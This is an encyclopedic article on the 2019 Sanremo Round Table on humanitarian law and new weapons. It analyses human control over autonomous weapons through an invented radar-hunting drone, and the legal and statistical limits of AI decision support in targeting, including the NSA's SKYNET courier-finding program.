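# The 2019 Sanremo Round Table on New Technology in Warfare and the Role of Human Judgement

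## The 2019 meeting: organisers, speakers and published record

The 42nd Sanremo Round Table was a conference on new military technology and the law of war, held in Sanremo, Italy, from 4 to 6 September 2019. Its title was "Whither the human in armed conflict? IHL implications of new technology in warfare". The International Institute of Humanitarian Law (the Institute), an independent non-profit body based in the town, organised it with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation founded in 1863. The title reflected a practical worry, because software and machines were taking over more of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets, and the law governing attacks had developed on the assumption that people do this work.

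### The law under discussion

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Its best-known treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The first covers wounded and sick soldiers on land, the second the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, the third prisoners of war, and the fourth civilians, especially those in enemy hands. The ICRC lawyer Cordula Droege pointed out in *We must be vigilant in guarding against the erosion of humanitarian law* that states negotiated the 429 articles in only four months. Every state has since ratified the Conventions.

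The Geneva Conventions contain little about how to conduct attacks. The rules on choosing targets and weapons come largely from Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers wars between states. Additional Protocol II, a much shorter treaty from the same year, covers civil wars. The United States, several of whose military lawyers were on the Sanremo programme, has never ratified Protocol I, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The meeting marked seventy years of the Conventions, but much of the discussion concerned Protocol I, which is newer and has fewer parties.

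The four rules that matter most for new weapons include distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, so gunners may shell a tank depot but not the housing estate across the road. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates, such as bringing down a full block of flats to destroy one parked lorry. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, so a commander who can hit a bridge at night, when nobody is crossing, should not hit it at noon.

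The fourth rule is legal review. Article 36 of Protocol I obliges a state to check that international law permits the use of a new weapon before adopting it. A defence ministry that wants a missile that selects its own targets must first establish whether troops could use it without hitting civilians at random. Each state conducts its own review, and the Protocol does not oblige it to publish the result.

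### The Institute, the Round Table and the programme

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law was founded in 1970. It marked its fortieth anniversary with a Round Table on "global violence" that drew more than 300 people, according to its *Global Violence* (2022). The Round Table is the Institute's flagship event, where scholars, diplomats and officers "meet informally" each year, in the words of the advance notice, *On the 70th anniversary of the Geneva Conventions* (2019). It does not make law or bind governments. A disclaimer on the ICRC's page for the 2020 meeting, *43rd Sanremo Round Table on "New Dimensions and Challenges of Urban Warfare"*, describes the presentations as the participants' personal views.

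The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *42nd Sanremo Round Table on Current Issues of IHL* describes the organisers' premise for 2019: an "already unbalanced relationship" between growing military technology and the legal frameworks that limit its use, and a law that may seem unable to keep pace. The same page puts attendance at around 200. The Institute's *Newsletter N. 80* (2019), published after the event, reports more than 200 participants and 34 speakers. The figure of 34 fits the programme if one counts the panellists, the eight chairs and the keynote speaker, but not the people who gave welcomes and messages.

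The programme, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Whither the human in armed conflict?* (2019), set out eight sessions:

1. The Geneva Conventions at 70: how wars, weapons and battlefields changed over a century.
2. Cyber warfare: its possible human cost, its military uses, and whether existing rules suffice.
3. Autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention: how much human control the law already requires.
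4. Artificial intelligence: the state of the technology, its military uses, and legal limits on targeting and detention.
5. Outer space: how armed forces use it, and what space law and IHL allow there.
6. Urban warfare: whether new technology makes it more precise or more destructive.
7. Humanitarian work: what digital tools offer aid agencies, and what risks come with the data.
8. The way forward: a conversation about current initiatives by states and industry.

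The programme gives a fair idea of whom the organisers wanted to attend, though some speakers may have dropped out. It lists military lawyers and officers from the United States, France, the United Kingdom and one of NATO's two strategic headquarters. An associate professor from the National Defence University of China's People's Liberation Army was on the outer space panel, and retired Dutch and Italian generals were to chair sessions. The programme also lists ambassadors or foreign ministry officials from Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, Brazil and Italy.

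The programme includes two companies, Microsoft and the German chemicals group BASF, whose security engineer was due to talk about the human cost of cyber attacks. It also includes two campaign groups, Privacy International and Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on autonomous weapons and is named after the legal review provision. The UN refugee agency supplied a speaker on humanitarian technology. No arms manufacturer appears, although several sessions focused on what weapons can technically do. Nobody from an African or Arab institution appears either, although the Qatar Red Crescent supported interpretation into Arabic.

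The organisers and speakers overlapped. The day after the meeting, the Institute's new Council elected Edoardo Greppi to succeed Fausto Pocar as president. The Institute's newsletter lists four people who had chaired or addressed sessions among the Council's new members. Helen Durham, the ICRC's director of international law and policy, also joined the Council.

### The opening session and the look back over a century

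Durham and Pocar were scheduled to open and close the meeting. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, contributed a video message. The newsletter quotes none of them, but Maurer and Durham spoke on the same subjects elsewhere.

Maurer's theme in the anniversary year was how unlikely an agreement like the Conventions would be today. In a speech of 13 March 2019, which the ICRC published, he called it "almost unthinkable in today's shaky multilateral system". He said the drafters had succeeded because they accepted that states have legitimate security interests and balanced military necessity with humanitarian concern. On 23 September, less than three weeks after Sanremo, he appeared at the United Nations with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and described digital space as the next frontier in war. He added that the digital transformation was also affecting humanitarian organisations.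 The ICRC's *Like in physical war, trust and truth will be the first victims* (2019) takes its title from that appearance.

Durham addressed the question in the Round Table's title more directly at another conference, which the Geneva Academy's *Successful Third Edition of the Conference on Current Issues in Armed Conflict* summarises. Durham argued there for keeping human control over new and emerging technologies, and illustrated the danger with Daenerys Targaryen, the *Game of Thrones* character who burns a city from the back of a dragon. The comparison is odd for autonomous weapons because the dragon had a rider who gave the orders, so it instead illustrates that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct.

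Yoram Dinstein, emeritus professor at Tel Aviv University, was to give the keynote, "International Humanitarian Law: changing and unchanging 70 years after the Geneva Conventions". The programme gives only the lecture's title, and the newsletter does not summarise the lecture. The title concerns the same problem as Session 1, for which the background is easier to fill in.

Gabriella Venturini, president of the Italian branch of the International Law Association, was to speak on the shift from wars between states to wars within them. The shift matters for technology because treaties regulate wars between states in detail, while Protocol II, which covers civil wars, has no article on legal review or proportionality. Lawyers therefore have to rest much of the case for restraint in civil wars on customary law, which is easier to dispute than a treaty text. Gloria Gaggioli of the University of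 Geneva was to trace how fighting moved "from land, to sea, to air" and from the trenches to the city.

Hitoshi Nasu, then at Exeter University, had the topic closest to the rest of the meeting, which was how the law has developed in response to new weapons. Jakob Kellenberger, Maurer's predecessor at the ICRC, had addressed the same subject in Sanremo at the 34th Round Table in 2011. He said that weapons have been regulated in two ways since the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned small exploding projectiles. Some rules are general principles that apply to every weapon, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Others are treaties against particular weapons, among them chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The speech was published as Kellenberger and Spoerri (2012) in *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies*.

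Nasu's earlier work shows the first track in practice. In the 2012 article *Nanotechnology and challenges to international humanitarian law*, Nasu assessed nanotechnology, which no treaty names, against four obligations: the legality of the weapon, distinction, proportionality and precaution. Nasu's later book chapter on artificial intelligence covers military operations, weapons reviews and export controls, according to the University of Exeter's *Prof Hitoshi Nasu contributes chapter on artificial intelligence and international humanitarian law*. Nearly everything else on the 2019 programme concerns the dispute over whether general rules of this kind are enough for autonomous weapons or whether states need a second-track treaty.

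### What had changed since 2011

The 2011 meeting had also been about new weapons, and Kellenberger's keynote there helps show how far the discussion had moved by 2019. Kellenberger ranked machines by their independence. The least independent were remote-controlled systems such as drones, which a person operates from a distance. Next came automated systems, which work on their own once troops have deployed them, such as sensor-fused munitions, certain anti-vehicle mines, and a sentry gun that fires or holds fire after checking a spoken password. The most independent were autonomous systems, which would "learn or adapt their functioning in response to changing circumstances". Kellenberger said that these "have not yet been weaponised" and that programming them to apply IHL was a "monumental" challenge that might prove impossible.

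That statement is easy to misread today because the ICRC has since widened its definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition now covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whether or not it learns, and so includes Kellenberger's sentry gun. The wider definition explains part of the apparent change between 2011 and 2019, from a technology that did not exist to one that needed urgent rules.

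Kellenberger saw possible benefits in the technology. A robot might behave more cautiously than a frightened soldier, and operators who fire from a safe distance may have time to choose the target and the moment with care. If a new weapon would achieve the same advantage with less harm to civilians, the duty of precaution in Article 57 of Protocol I might even oblige a commander to consider it. But Kellenberger worried about reliability in battle, because it was unclear how an automated system would tell a wounded fighter from an able one or weigh incidental civilian deaths. Kellenberger wanted states to consider the legal and ethical issues before anyone developed or deployed autonomous systems.

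Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, closed the 2011 meeting by acknowledging uncertainty about the technology, but he said that lawyers should not overstate it. He argued that they could judge weapons by their effects, just as most people know what bombing does without being able to fly an aeroplane. He was more troubled by how little anyone knew about the harm from weapons already in use, especially drones. He also doubted that autonomous weapons would end accountability, because a human being always switches the robot on at some point, and that person and the party to the conflict are responsible for the decision (Spoerri 2011, *Round table on new weapon technologies and IHL*).

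The argument works better for states than for soldiers. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever means they use. A war crimes conviction generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, and someone who activated a machine that adapts to its surroundings may have had neither. Spoerri identifies a person to hold responsible but does not show that this person could have foreseen the attack, which is a large part of why the ICRC turned its attention to control.

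By 2019 that move was complete, and states were formally discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, in the group of governmental experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Whether to negotiate binding rules was one of the open questions. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for that group, starts from the need to keep human control over weapon systems and the use of force, for legal and ethical reasons. In June 2018 the ICRC had consulted independent specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence on what such control would mean technically. Kellenberger had asked whether a machine could comply with the law, but the later question was what people must still do themselves. Maurer returned to that question in the speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, when he presented a new ICRC position on these weapons.

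The rest of the agenda had also changed since 2011, when Kellenberger admitted that nobody knew precisely what the humanitarian consequences of cyber operations could be. In 2019, cyber operations had a full session, with an industrial security engineer as the first speaker. Artificial intelligence, which Kellenberger had discussed in a few sentences of his speech, also had its own session.

### The proceedings

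The International Institute of Humanitarian Law publishes a volume after each Round Table. The volume from the 2016 meeting, which was also about weapons, follows the usual form. *Weapons and international rule of law* (2017) opens with a preface by Pocar and the opening addresses, then prints the papers session by session, including a panel on legal reviews. The book from the 2018 meeting, on detention, came out in July 2019, some ten months after the event.

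The International Institute of Humanitarian Law lists the 2019 volume as the 42nd in the series in *Round Table on IHL*, a list of publications, and announces its publication in a separate notice. Neither source includes an editor, publisher, year of publication or any chapter titles. The notice mentions the spread of autonomous weapons and the risks of using them in cities, which suggests that the Institute considered these topics of particular interest, but it does not indicate which talks were published.

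The ICRC's library in Geneva would be the natural place to find the chapters, because it catalogues each one separately and tries to acquire new work as soon as it appears. Its three bibliographies for 2020 do not list the volume under weapons, but they do list work that several of the speakers were writing at the time. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law* (2020) lists a chapter on whether new technology further blurs the line between combatants and civilians, by Michael Meier, a US Army lawyer who was due to speak on autonomous weapons. It also lists one by Nasu and Sephora Sultana on invisibility technology and perfidy, the unlawful use of a feigned protected status to kill or capture an enemy. The ICRC's *IHL Bibliography* (2020) lists Dinstein's article on the special features of urban warfare.

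In the ICRC's *Bibliography 2nd Issue 2020 International Humanitarian Law* (2021), the entry closest to the question in the Round Table's title is a June 2020 report on the limits of autonomy in weapon systems and the practical elements of human control, published jointly by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Netta Goussac, one of its four authors, had been scheduled to chair the Sanremo session on autonomous weapons nine months earlier.

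## How much human control the law requires over autonomous weapons

In Session 3, two speakers were to consider a scenario involving autonomous weapons and say what human control it needed, both to comply with IHL and to be ethically acceptable. The speakers were Richard Moyes, managing director of the campaign group Article 36, and Michael Meier, a retired colonel who advised the US Army's Judge Advocate General on the law of war. Netta Goussac of the ICRC's arms unit was to chair the session.

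The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's programme does not describe the scenario, and its newsletter does not report the answers, so the example below is invented. The views applied to it are those that Moyes, the ICRC and the US government published at about the same time. Meier may have disagreed with his government on some points.

### A weapon that hunts for radars

The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapon systems in almost the same way as the ICRC. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, its report for the anniversary year, the ICRC puts most weight on the fact that the weapon's surroundings trigger the attack. Someone switches the weapon on, and it attacks later, when something nearby matches a stored description of a target. The user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. Some air defence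 systems already work this way without needing artificial intelligence.

Germany proposed a much narrower definition, covering only machines that reason about a changing situation without pre-defined goals. That definition would exclude nearly all weapons in service. Moyes suspected that some states resisted a broad definition because a treaty might then cover weapons they already owned.

For the illustration, take a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area, listens for radio signals and dives on the source when a signal matches its list. Israel Aerospace Industries makes a radar-hunting weapon of this kind, the Harpy. A commander might use such a weapon in three ways:

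| | Desert | Coast | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One model of air defence radar | Any radar in a broad frequency band | Handheld radios that enemy infantry carry |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Area | 25 square kilometres | 2,000 square kilometres | 1 square kilometre |
| Civilians | None | Ferries, fishing boats, a harbour | Residents who have not left |

### Control, meaningful control and judgement

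"Human control", the broadest of the terms in use, means people's ability to determine and limit what a weapon attacks, where, when and with what effects. People can exercise it to varying degrees when they develop a weapon, when they activate it and while it operates. The ICRC holds that control in the design alone is not enough. All three uses in the table involve some human control, because a person sets the boundary and the time limit, so the term alone does little to distinguish them.

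"Meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 has promoted since 2013, sets a threshold. In Moyes's account, a commander has such control only if they know enough about the weapon and the place to make a real legal judgement about the attack, and this requires limits on area and duration. The desert use meets this threshold, but the coastal use almost certainly doesn't, because nobody can know at noon which boats will have their radars on at five.

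Supporters of the phrase disagree about what follows from it. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described meaningful human control and a ban as "two sides of the same coin". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argued against a single standard for every weapon and thought milder forms of control might be enough for certain defensive systems, and for other weapons in very limited settings. The desert use could be one such case.

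The US phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive. It concerns the quality of a person's decision, not the person's control over the weapon. An operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. A commander might exercise judgement by studying the coast for a week, then give up control by launching a weapon that nobody can recall. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) blurred this difference by listing the US phrase as one level of human control, alongside "significant" and "effective" control.

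The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment, and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes the directive's wording as a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons whose programming makes targeting "decisions". The appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The desert use would easily meet this standard. The coastal use might too, if the commander had good intelligence on shipping and reason to expect few civilian radars. The flexibility is sensible for a military that operates everything from missile defences to mine-hunting robots, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that a commander exercised too little judgement.

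### The ICRC's legal argument and the US reply

The ICRC argues that existing law already limits autonomy, even though no treaty mentions it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Duties under IHL fall on people.
2. Those duties require judgements about a particular attack in its particular circumstances.
3. A user who cannot foresee the target, time and place of an attack cannot make those judgements.
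4. Existing law therefore limits how much autonomy a weapon may have.

Hardly anyone disputes that the legal duties fall on people. Many delegations said so in the group of governmental experts in Geneva, according to the group's summary of its 2019 discussions, GGE on LAWS (2019). The United States, however, concludes from this that the machine need not be able to tell whether something is a military objective. In its view, even a fairly simple weapon can be lawful if the person using it picks the right place and time.

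Disagreement starts with the judgement about a particular attack. The ICRC holds that combatants must assess distinction, proportionality and precautions reasonably close in time to the attack, and that planning assumptions must remain valid until the weapon strikes. The assumption that no civilians are present in the desert should still hold after twenty minutes, but an assumption about shipping off the coast could be out of date within an hour.

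The United States replies that the law sets no fixed level of control, and that commanders are judged on decisions they make in good faith with the information available to them. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this good-faith standard in 1948, when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawful destruction in northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the tribunal judged him on how things had looked to him at the time. But Rendulic was assessing a situation that already existed, whereas the commander on the coast is assessing one that has not yet arisen and, even when acting in good faith, lacks facts about a ferry that is still in port.

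How much human judgement the law requires also depends on what counts as one attack. If six hours of hunting are one attack, one judgement at launch covers every strike, whereas a person must judge each dive that counts as a separate attack. Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but sets no maximum size. The NGO Article 36 wants the unit kept small, because otherwise a commander could make a single legal decision for a whole campaign. Protocol I partly supports this position, since it forbids bombarding several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one.

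The premise about foresight is the weakest, at least when stated without qualification. The desert commander does not know which radar the weapon will hit, or when or where. This ignorance is harmless because every radar that could match is a lawful target and nobody else is nearby. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as one use of autonomy, attacking specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The desert case suggests that this can be lawful. A better premise would be that users must be able to foresee whether anything the weapon might hit is protected, and what harm its strikes might do to people nearby. The ICRC comes close to this when it writes that users are uncertain "to varying degrees".

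The amended premise still supports the conclusion in extreme cases. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if it is unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space. The United States has little reason to object, since a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target is indiscriminate under rules it already accepts. The ICRC also concedes that existing rules "do not provide all the answers". They do not specify how much supervision a weapon needs, how predictable it must be or how large an area it may search. The argument therefore excludes a weapon that roams a whole country for a month and permits the desert use, but it leaves the coastal use open to dispute.

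### Whether autonomy could protect civilians

The United States also argues that autonomy could strengthen the implementation of IHL. It made this argument to other states at the expert group's March 2019 session, where it presented its paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The United States (2020) later gave the example of technology that reduces the need to fire immediately in self-defence. It also pointed to systems that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, a task for which human reactions are often too slow.

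On the coast, the argument would favour a better radar-hunting weapon that recognises ferries' signals and does not fire on them. Protocol I already obliges attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm, but Moyes objected to relying on such weapons. IHL presumes that people and objects are civilian in case of doubt, whereas a weapon with a list of protected things spares only what it recognises. A ferry with an unusual radar, or an ambulance with mud over its red cross, would lose its protection. Commanders might also launch more attacks in places they knew little about, because they trusted the weapon to identify what to spare. Moyes was less worried by a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire, since crews can anticipate most of what might go wrong.

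These objections do not refute the US claim, which is partly empirical. Tests could show that an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than the alternative. But proportionality depends on the harm a commander expects from a particular attack, and a good average record is only some evidence of what to expect. A weapon that did well in trials over open water could still be a poor choice near a busy harbour.

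### Moyes's target profiles

Moyes had set out a way of analysing such cases just before Sanremo, in Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), which is dated August 2019. The paper separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as an artillery shell fired at coordinates, from weapons that apply force to a "what". The second kind analyses sensor data and applies force if the data fit a target profile, the set of conditions under which the weapon will strike. The profile might be a weight, the heat-shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or a radar signature.

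A landmine is the simplest example. An anti-personnel mine may have a spring that sets it off under more than 10 kilograms. Its designers intend it for enemy soldiers, but its profile is "anything heavier than 10 kilograms", which includes children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kilograms, so fewer unintended things set it off. In both cases, the danger is that something the user does not mean to hit will match the profile.

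Suppose ten radars on the coast match the target profile and two of them are on ferries. A single weapon choosing at random has a 20% chance of hitting a ferry. If the commander sends five weapons and each picks a different radar, the chance that they target at least one ferry rises to 78%. Moyes, without giving figures, made the general point that every further application of force adds to the risk and that larger warheads add to the harm.

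A commander therefore has to understand everything that fits the profile, including unintended targets. Machine learning can make this difficult, because a system may react to features that no person would notice and may mistake things for the target that look nothing like it. Profiles that change during use are worse, since the commander approved an earlier version. Moyes foresaw a loophole in legal review, in which a state might review a weapon once, approve its ability to rewrite its own profile, and then treat each new profile as already approved.

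Moyes's proposed rules include a ban on profiles that change in use and a duty on users to understand what their weapons will strike. Where both civilian and military objects match a profile, he suggested prohibiting the weapon's use in places where they mix, or requiring the attacker to keep civilians out. Either rule would stop the coastal attack as planned. Moyes admitted existing law does not give straightforward answers on these points, so his rules are mostly a proposal for new law. He also left open how large an area could be and how long a mission could last, and thought numerical limits on force might be "inevitably arbitrary".

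### People as targets

Using the weapon in a town raises other legal problems. IHL prohibits attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or lie wounded, but they may still have radios. Medics, who are also protected, carry radios too. Moyes doubted that any sensor could identify combatants reliably, and warned against profiles that rely on age, race or gender. He noted that American assessments of drone strikes had reportedly assumed that men of "military age" were combatants.

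The ethical objection would remain even if the sensors were perfect. Moyes argued that a weapon that targets people reduces them to data points and kills them for matching a pattern, and that this degrades soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC likewise links moral responsibility and human dignity to human agency in decisions to use force. It is most concerned about weapons designed to target people directly, and accepts that ethical limits may go beyond existing law. ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay on meaningful human control, separates dignity from accountability. The distinction is useful because better record-keeping might make it easier to hold someone responsible but would not restore anyone's dignity.

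Critics of the dignity argument can reply that a shell fired from twenty kilometres away shows no more respect for the person it kills than an autonomous weapon does. Its defenders answer that a human being at least decided on that attack. It is unclear how much this should matter to the victim, and people can reject the argument without being wrong about IHL. Moyes's objection is also limited to targeting people, which he distinguished from harming them as a result of targeting something else. It therefore does not cover the desert strike, even if the strike kills the radar's crew.

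### Practical limits

In June 2019 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC held a workshop on the practical elements of human control. The participants included Moyes and Raja Chatila, the roboticist scheduled to open Sanremo's session on artificial intelligence. The resulting report, SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), turns the general idea of control into measures a commander could apply.

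Some of the measures restrict the weapon itself: the types of target, the area and duration of its operation, the scale of its effects, and whether it can shut itself down. Others concern the surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians away while it operates. The rest allow someone to supervise the weapon and intervene. The measures can partly substitute for one another. The desert strike might need no live supervision, because the mission is short and the ground is empty. On the coast, the commander could narrow the target profile to one military radar, cut the mission to half an hour and keep a radio link for calling it off.

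Supervision is probably the least dependable of these. In its August 2019 paper on robotics, the ICRC warned that operators may trust a machine too readily or lose track of what it is doing. An operator watching five aircraft may have only seconds to stop one from diving, and jamming can cut the operator's link to them.

### From guiding principles to negotiations

Thomas Hajnoczi, then Austria's director for disarmament, was on the programme for Session 8, the closing conversation about current initiatives. The newsletter does not quote him, but Austria had declared its support for a ban in April 2018 and joined Brazil and Chile that August in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control. At a later webinar, summarised in VCDNP's *AI on the Battlefield*, Hajnoczi stressed that any new weapon must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality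 and precautions. The United States agrees, but Austria thinks states also need to write down what compliance means for autonomous weapons.

The expert group had finished its 2019 discussions two weeks before Sanremo. It reaffirmed the guiding principles of 2018, among them that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019), it also added a principle that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of such weapons complies with international law. The principles don't specify how much interaction is enough. Article 36 (2019) complained that the principle on IHL added nothing, since nobody doubted that IHL applied, and that the text ignored human rights law, which matters when police use such weapons. The group works by consensus, so it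 could agree on a text only by keeping the wording vague.

In 2019 the ICRC called for "internationally agreed limits" without insisting on a treaty. In May 2021 it recommended new binding rules. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, as well as human supervision and a requirement that civilians be absent. Moyes had suggested a similar structure two years earlier. Under the ICRC's proposed rules, the town use would be illegal, the coastal use would break several requirements, and the desert use could go ahead under supervision.

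Austria then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single government has a veto. An overwhelming majority supported its resolution in 2023, according to EuroDIG's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026. Austria also hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* reports that Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, concluded there that states should explicitly prohibit systems that cannot comply with the law or are ethically unacceptable, and regulate all others. Banning systems that cannot comply would mostly restate existing law, but the ban on ethical grounds and the detailed regulation would be new.

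The United States maintained in 2024 that IHL already provides the applicable prohibitions and regulations, but it had joined several other states in proposing draft articles that explain how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. By then the two camps agreed that states should write rules, but disagreed about whether the rules should go beyond existing law and whether they should be legally binding.

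In November 2023, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to their review conference in 2026. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). According to the article, experts have two years to draft the text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. That schedule runs past 2026, the year the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president had set for a treaty. Until states agree on a text, the legality of an attack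 like the coastal one depends on existing IHL, as each government interprets it.

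## Artificial intelligence in decisions to attack and detain

Session 4 moved from weapons that select their own targets to software that helps people select them. Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University was to describe the state of machine learning, and Sean Moore, from the legal side of the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre, was to cover its military uses and possible limits. Heather Harrison Dinniss of the Swedish Defence University was to discuss the limits IHL sets on AI in targeting and detention. Andrea Farrés Jiménez, the winner of an essay competition, was to speak last. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's programme gives only the titles of these talks, but the ICRC had published its view of the subject three months earlier, and Farrés published on her topic within a year of the round table.

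An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people predictions or recommendations, such as a list of possible targets, but does not apply force. The same image-recognition program could draw a box around a truck on an analyst's screen or steer a missile into it. In the second case, the ICRC would call the program and missile together an autonomous weapon. In the first, a person is involved between the program's output and any attack, so much depends on what that person does.

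### Where the software enters a decision

Suppose an army suspects that an enemy unit is running its operations from a house in a village. Software could help at every step:

| Step | What software can do | What a person must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Sort drone video, phone intercepts and satellite images | Which sources to trust, and whether they are out of date |
| Identifying the target | Rate the house as a probable command post | Whether it is a military objective, and who is inside |
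| Planning the attack | Estimate the blast damage and how many neighbours will be at home | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether another weapon or hour would reduce it |
| Carrying it out | Warn that a car has pulled up outside | Whether to call off the strike |

People are probably most tempted to leave the decision to software during planning, because the software produces numbers. It might estimate that an attack on a command post will kill four neighbours. It can't settle whether four is too many unless somebody has already set how many deaths a command post justifies, in which case that person made the proportionality judgement without ever seeing the village. Mistakes also pass from one stage to the next. An analyst who reads "probable command post" knows it is a guess, but the word "probable" may have been dropped by the time the planners choose a bomb.

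In detention, facial recognition at a checkpoint can match a driver to a wanted list, another program can score how dangerous he is, and months later a third can predict what he would do if released. In a war between states, the Fourth Geneva Convention lets a state intern civilians only when its security requires it, and obliges it to review each case. So an officer must decide whether the match is right and whether the man is a serious enough threat to detain, and a review board must later decide whether he still is. A score based on how other people with similar records behaved is weak evidence for these decisions, because the law requires an individual assessment of him.

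The ICRC compares these tools with the risk-assessment software that police and courts use for arrest, bail and sentencing, which is often criticised for bias and inaccuracy. War also makes some wrong predictions hard to detect. An army may find out that it has freed a dangerous man, but not that it is holding a harmless one, because he has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. A review can still release him, but there is no comparable remedy after an air strike.

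### A prize essay about SKYNET

The ICRC's *Essay competition* (2019) asked for up to 2,500 words, including footnotes, on either cyber warfare or artificial intelligence. Entrants had to be 35 or younger, or doctoral students no older than 38, and the reviewers did not see their names. The winner would speak in Sanremo and publish the essay in the proceedings. Farrés wrote her winning essay alongside a master's dissertation in Geneva, according to the Graduate Institute's *Masters graduate wins Sanremo New Voices competition*. In her title, she named the SKYNET programme and urged readers not to let artificial intelligence "lead the way" on distinction. Her separate blog post from August 2020, *Automatizing Patterns of Conduct* (Farrés, 2020), also covers SKYNET and the rule of distinction.

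SKYNET was a program of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, for finding couriers who carried messages for Al-Qaeda's leaders. Edward Snowden made it public by leaking the agency's slides. One presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET* (June 2012), starts from seven phones that belonged to known couriers. Analysts wanted to find phones that behaved similarly among about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan, and they used records of movement and calls, not the content of conversations. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member* (2015) reports that another presentation lists clues such as overnight trips, airport visits, frequent SIM card changes and a phone that only receives calls. Farrés adds that rarely using a phone, or switching it off, could also raise its owner's score.

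To test the method, the analysts left one courier's phone out of the training data, trained the software to tell the other six from random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this for each of the seven. At the setting that missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of 100,000 random phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

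Both rates sound excellent. Applied to 55 million phones, however, 0.18% comes to 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008% to 4,400. Now assume, purely for illustration, that 100 of the phones really belonged to couriers:

| | At 0.18% | At 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers' phones on the list | 50 | 50 |
| Other phones on the list | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Share of the list that is correct | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 89 |

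The list is mostly wrong because couriers are so rare. A tiny fraction of an enormous group of innocent people is still far larger than half of a small group of couriers. The result doesn't depend much on the choice of 100. For even the shorter list to be half right, there would have to be 8,800 couriers' phones in Pakistan.

These figures are rough. They count phones, and one person may have several. The 0.008% rate corresponds to eight phones in the test sample, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate by a couple of thousand. Seven couriers are too few to measure a miss rate precisely. Some of the people wrongly flagged as couriers might have been fighters who carried no messages. Still, the owners of randomly chosen Pakistani phones were overwhelmingly civilians, so most of the people wrongly flagged would have been civilians too.

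SKYNET looked better when the analysts ranked the phones by score. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, where fewer than one would be expected by chance, so SKYNET had evidently detected some real pattern. But people under surveillance are only suspects, so this measure counts a match with an earlier suspicion as a success even if that suspicion was mistaken.

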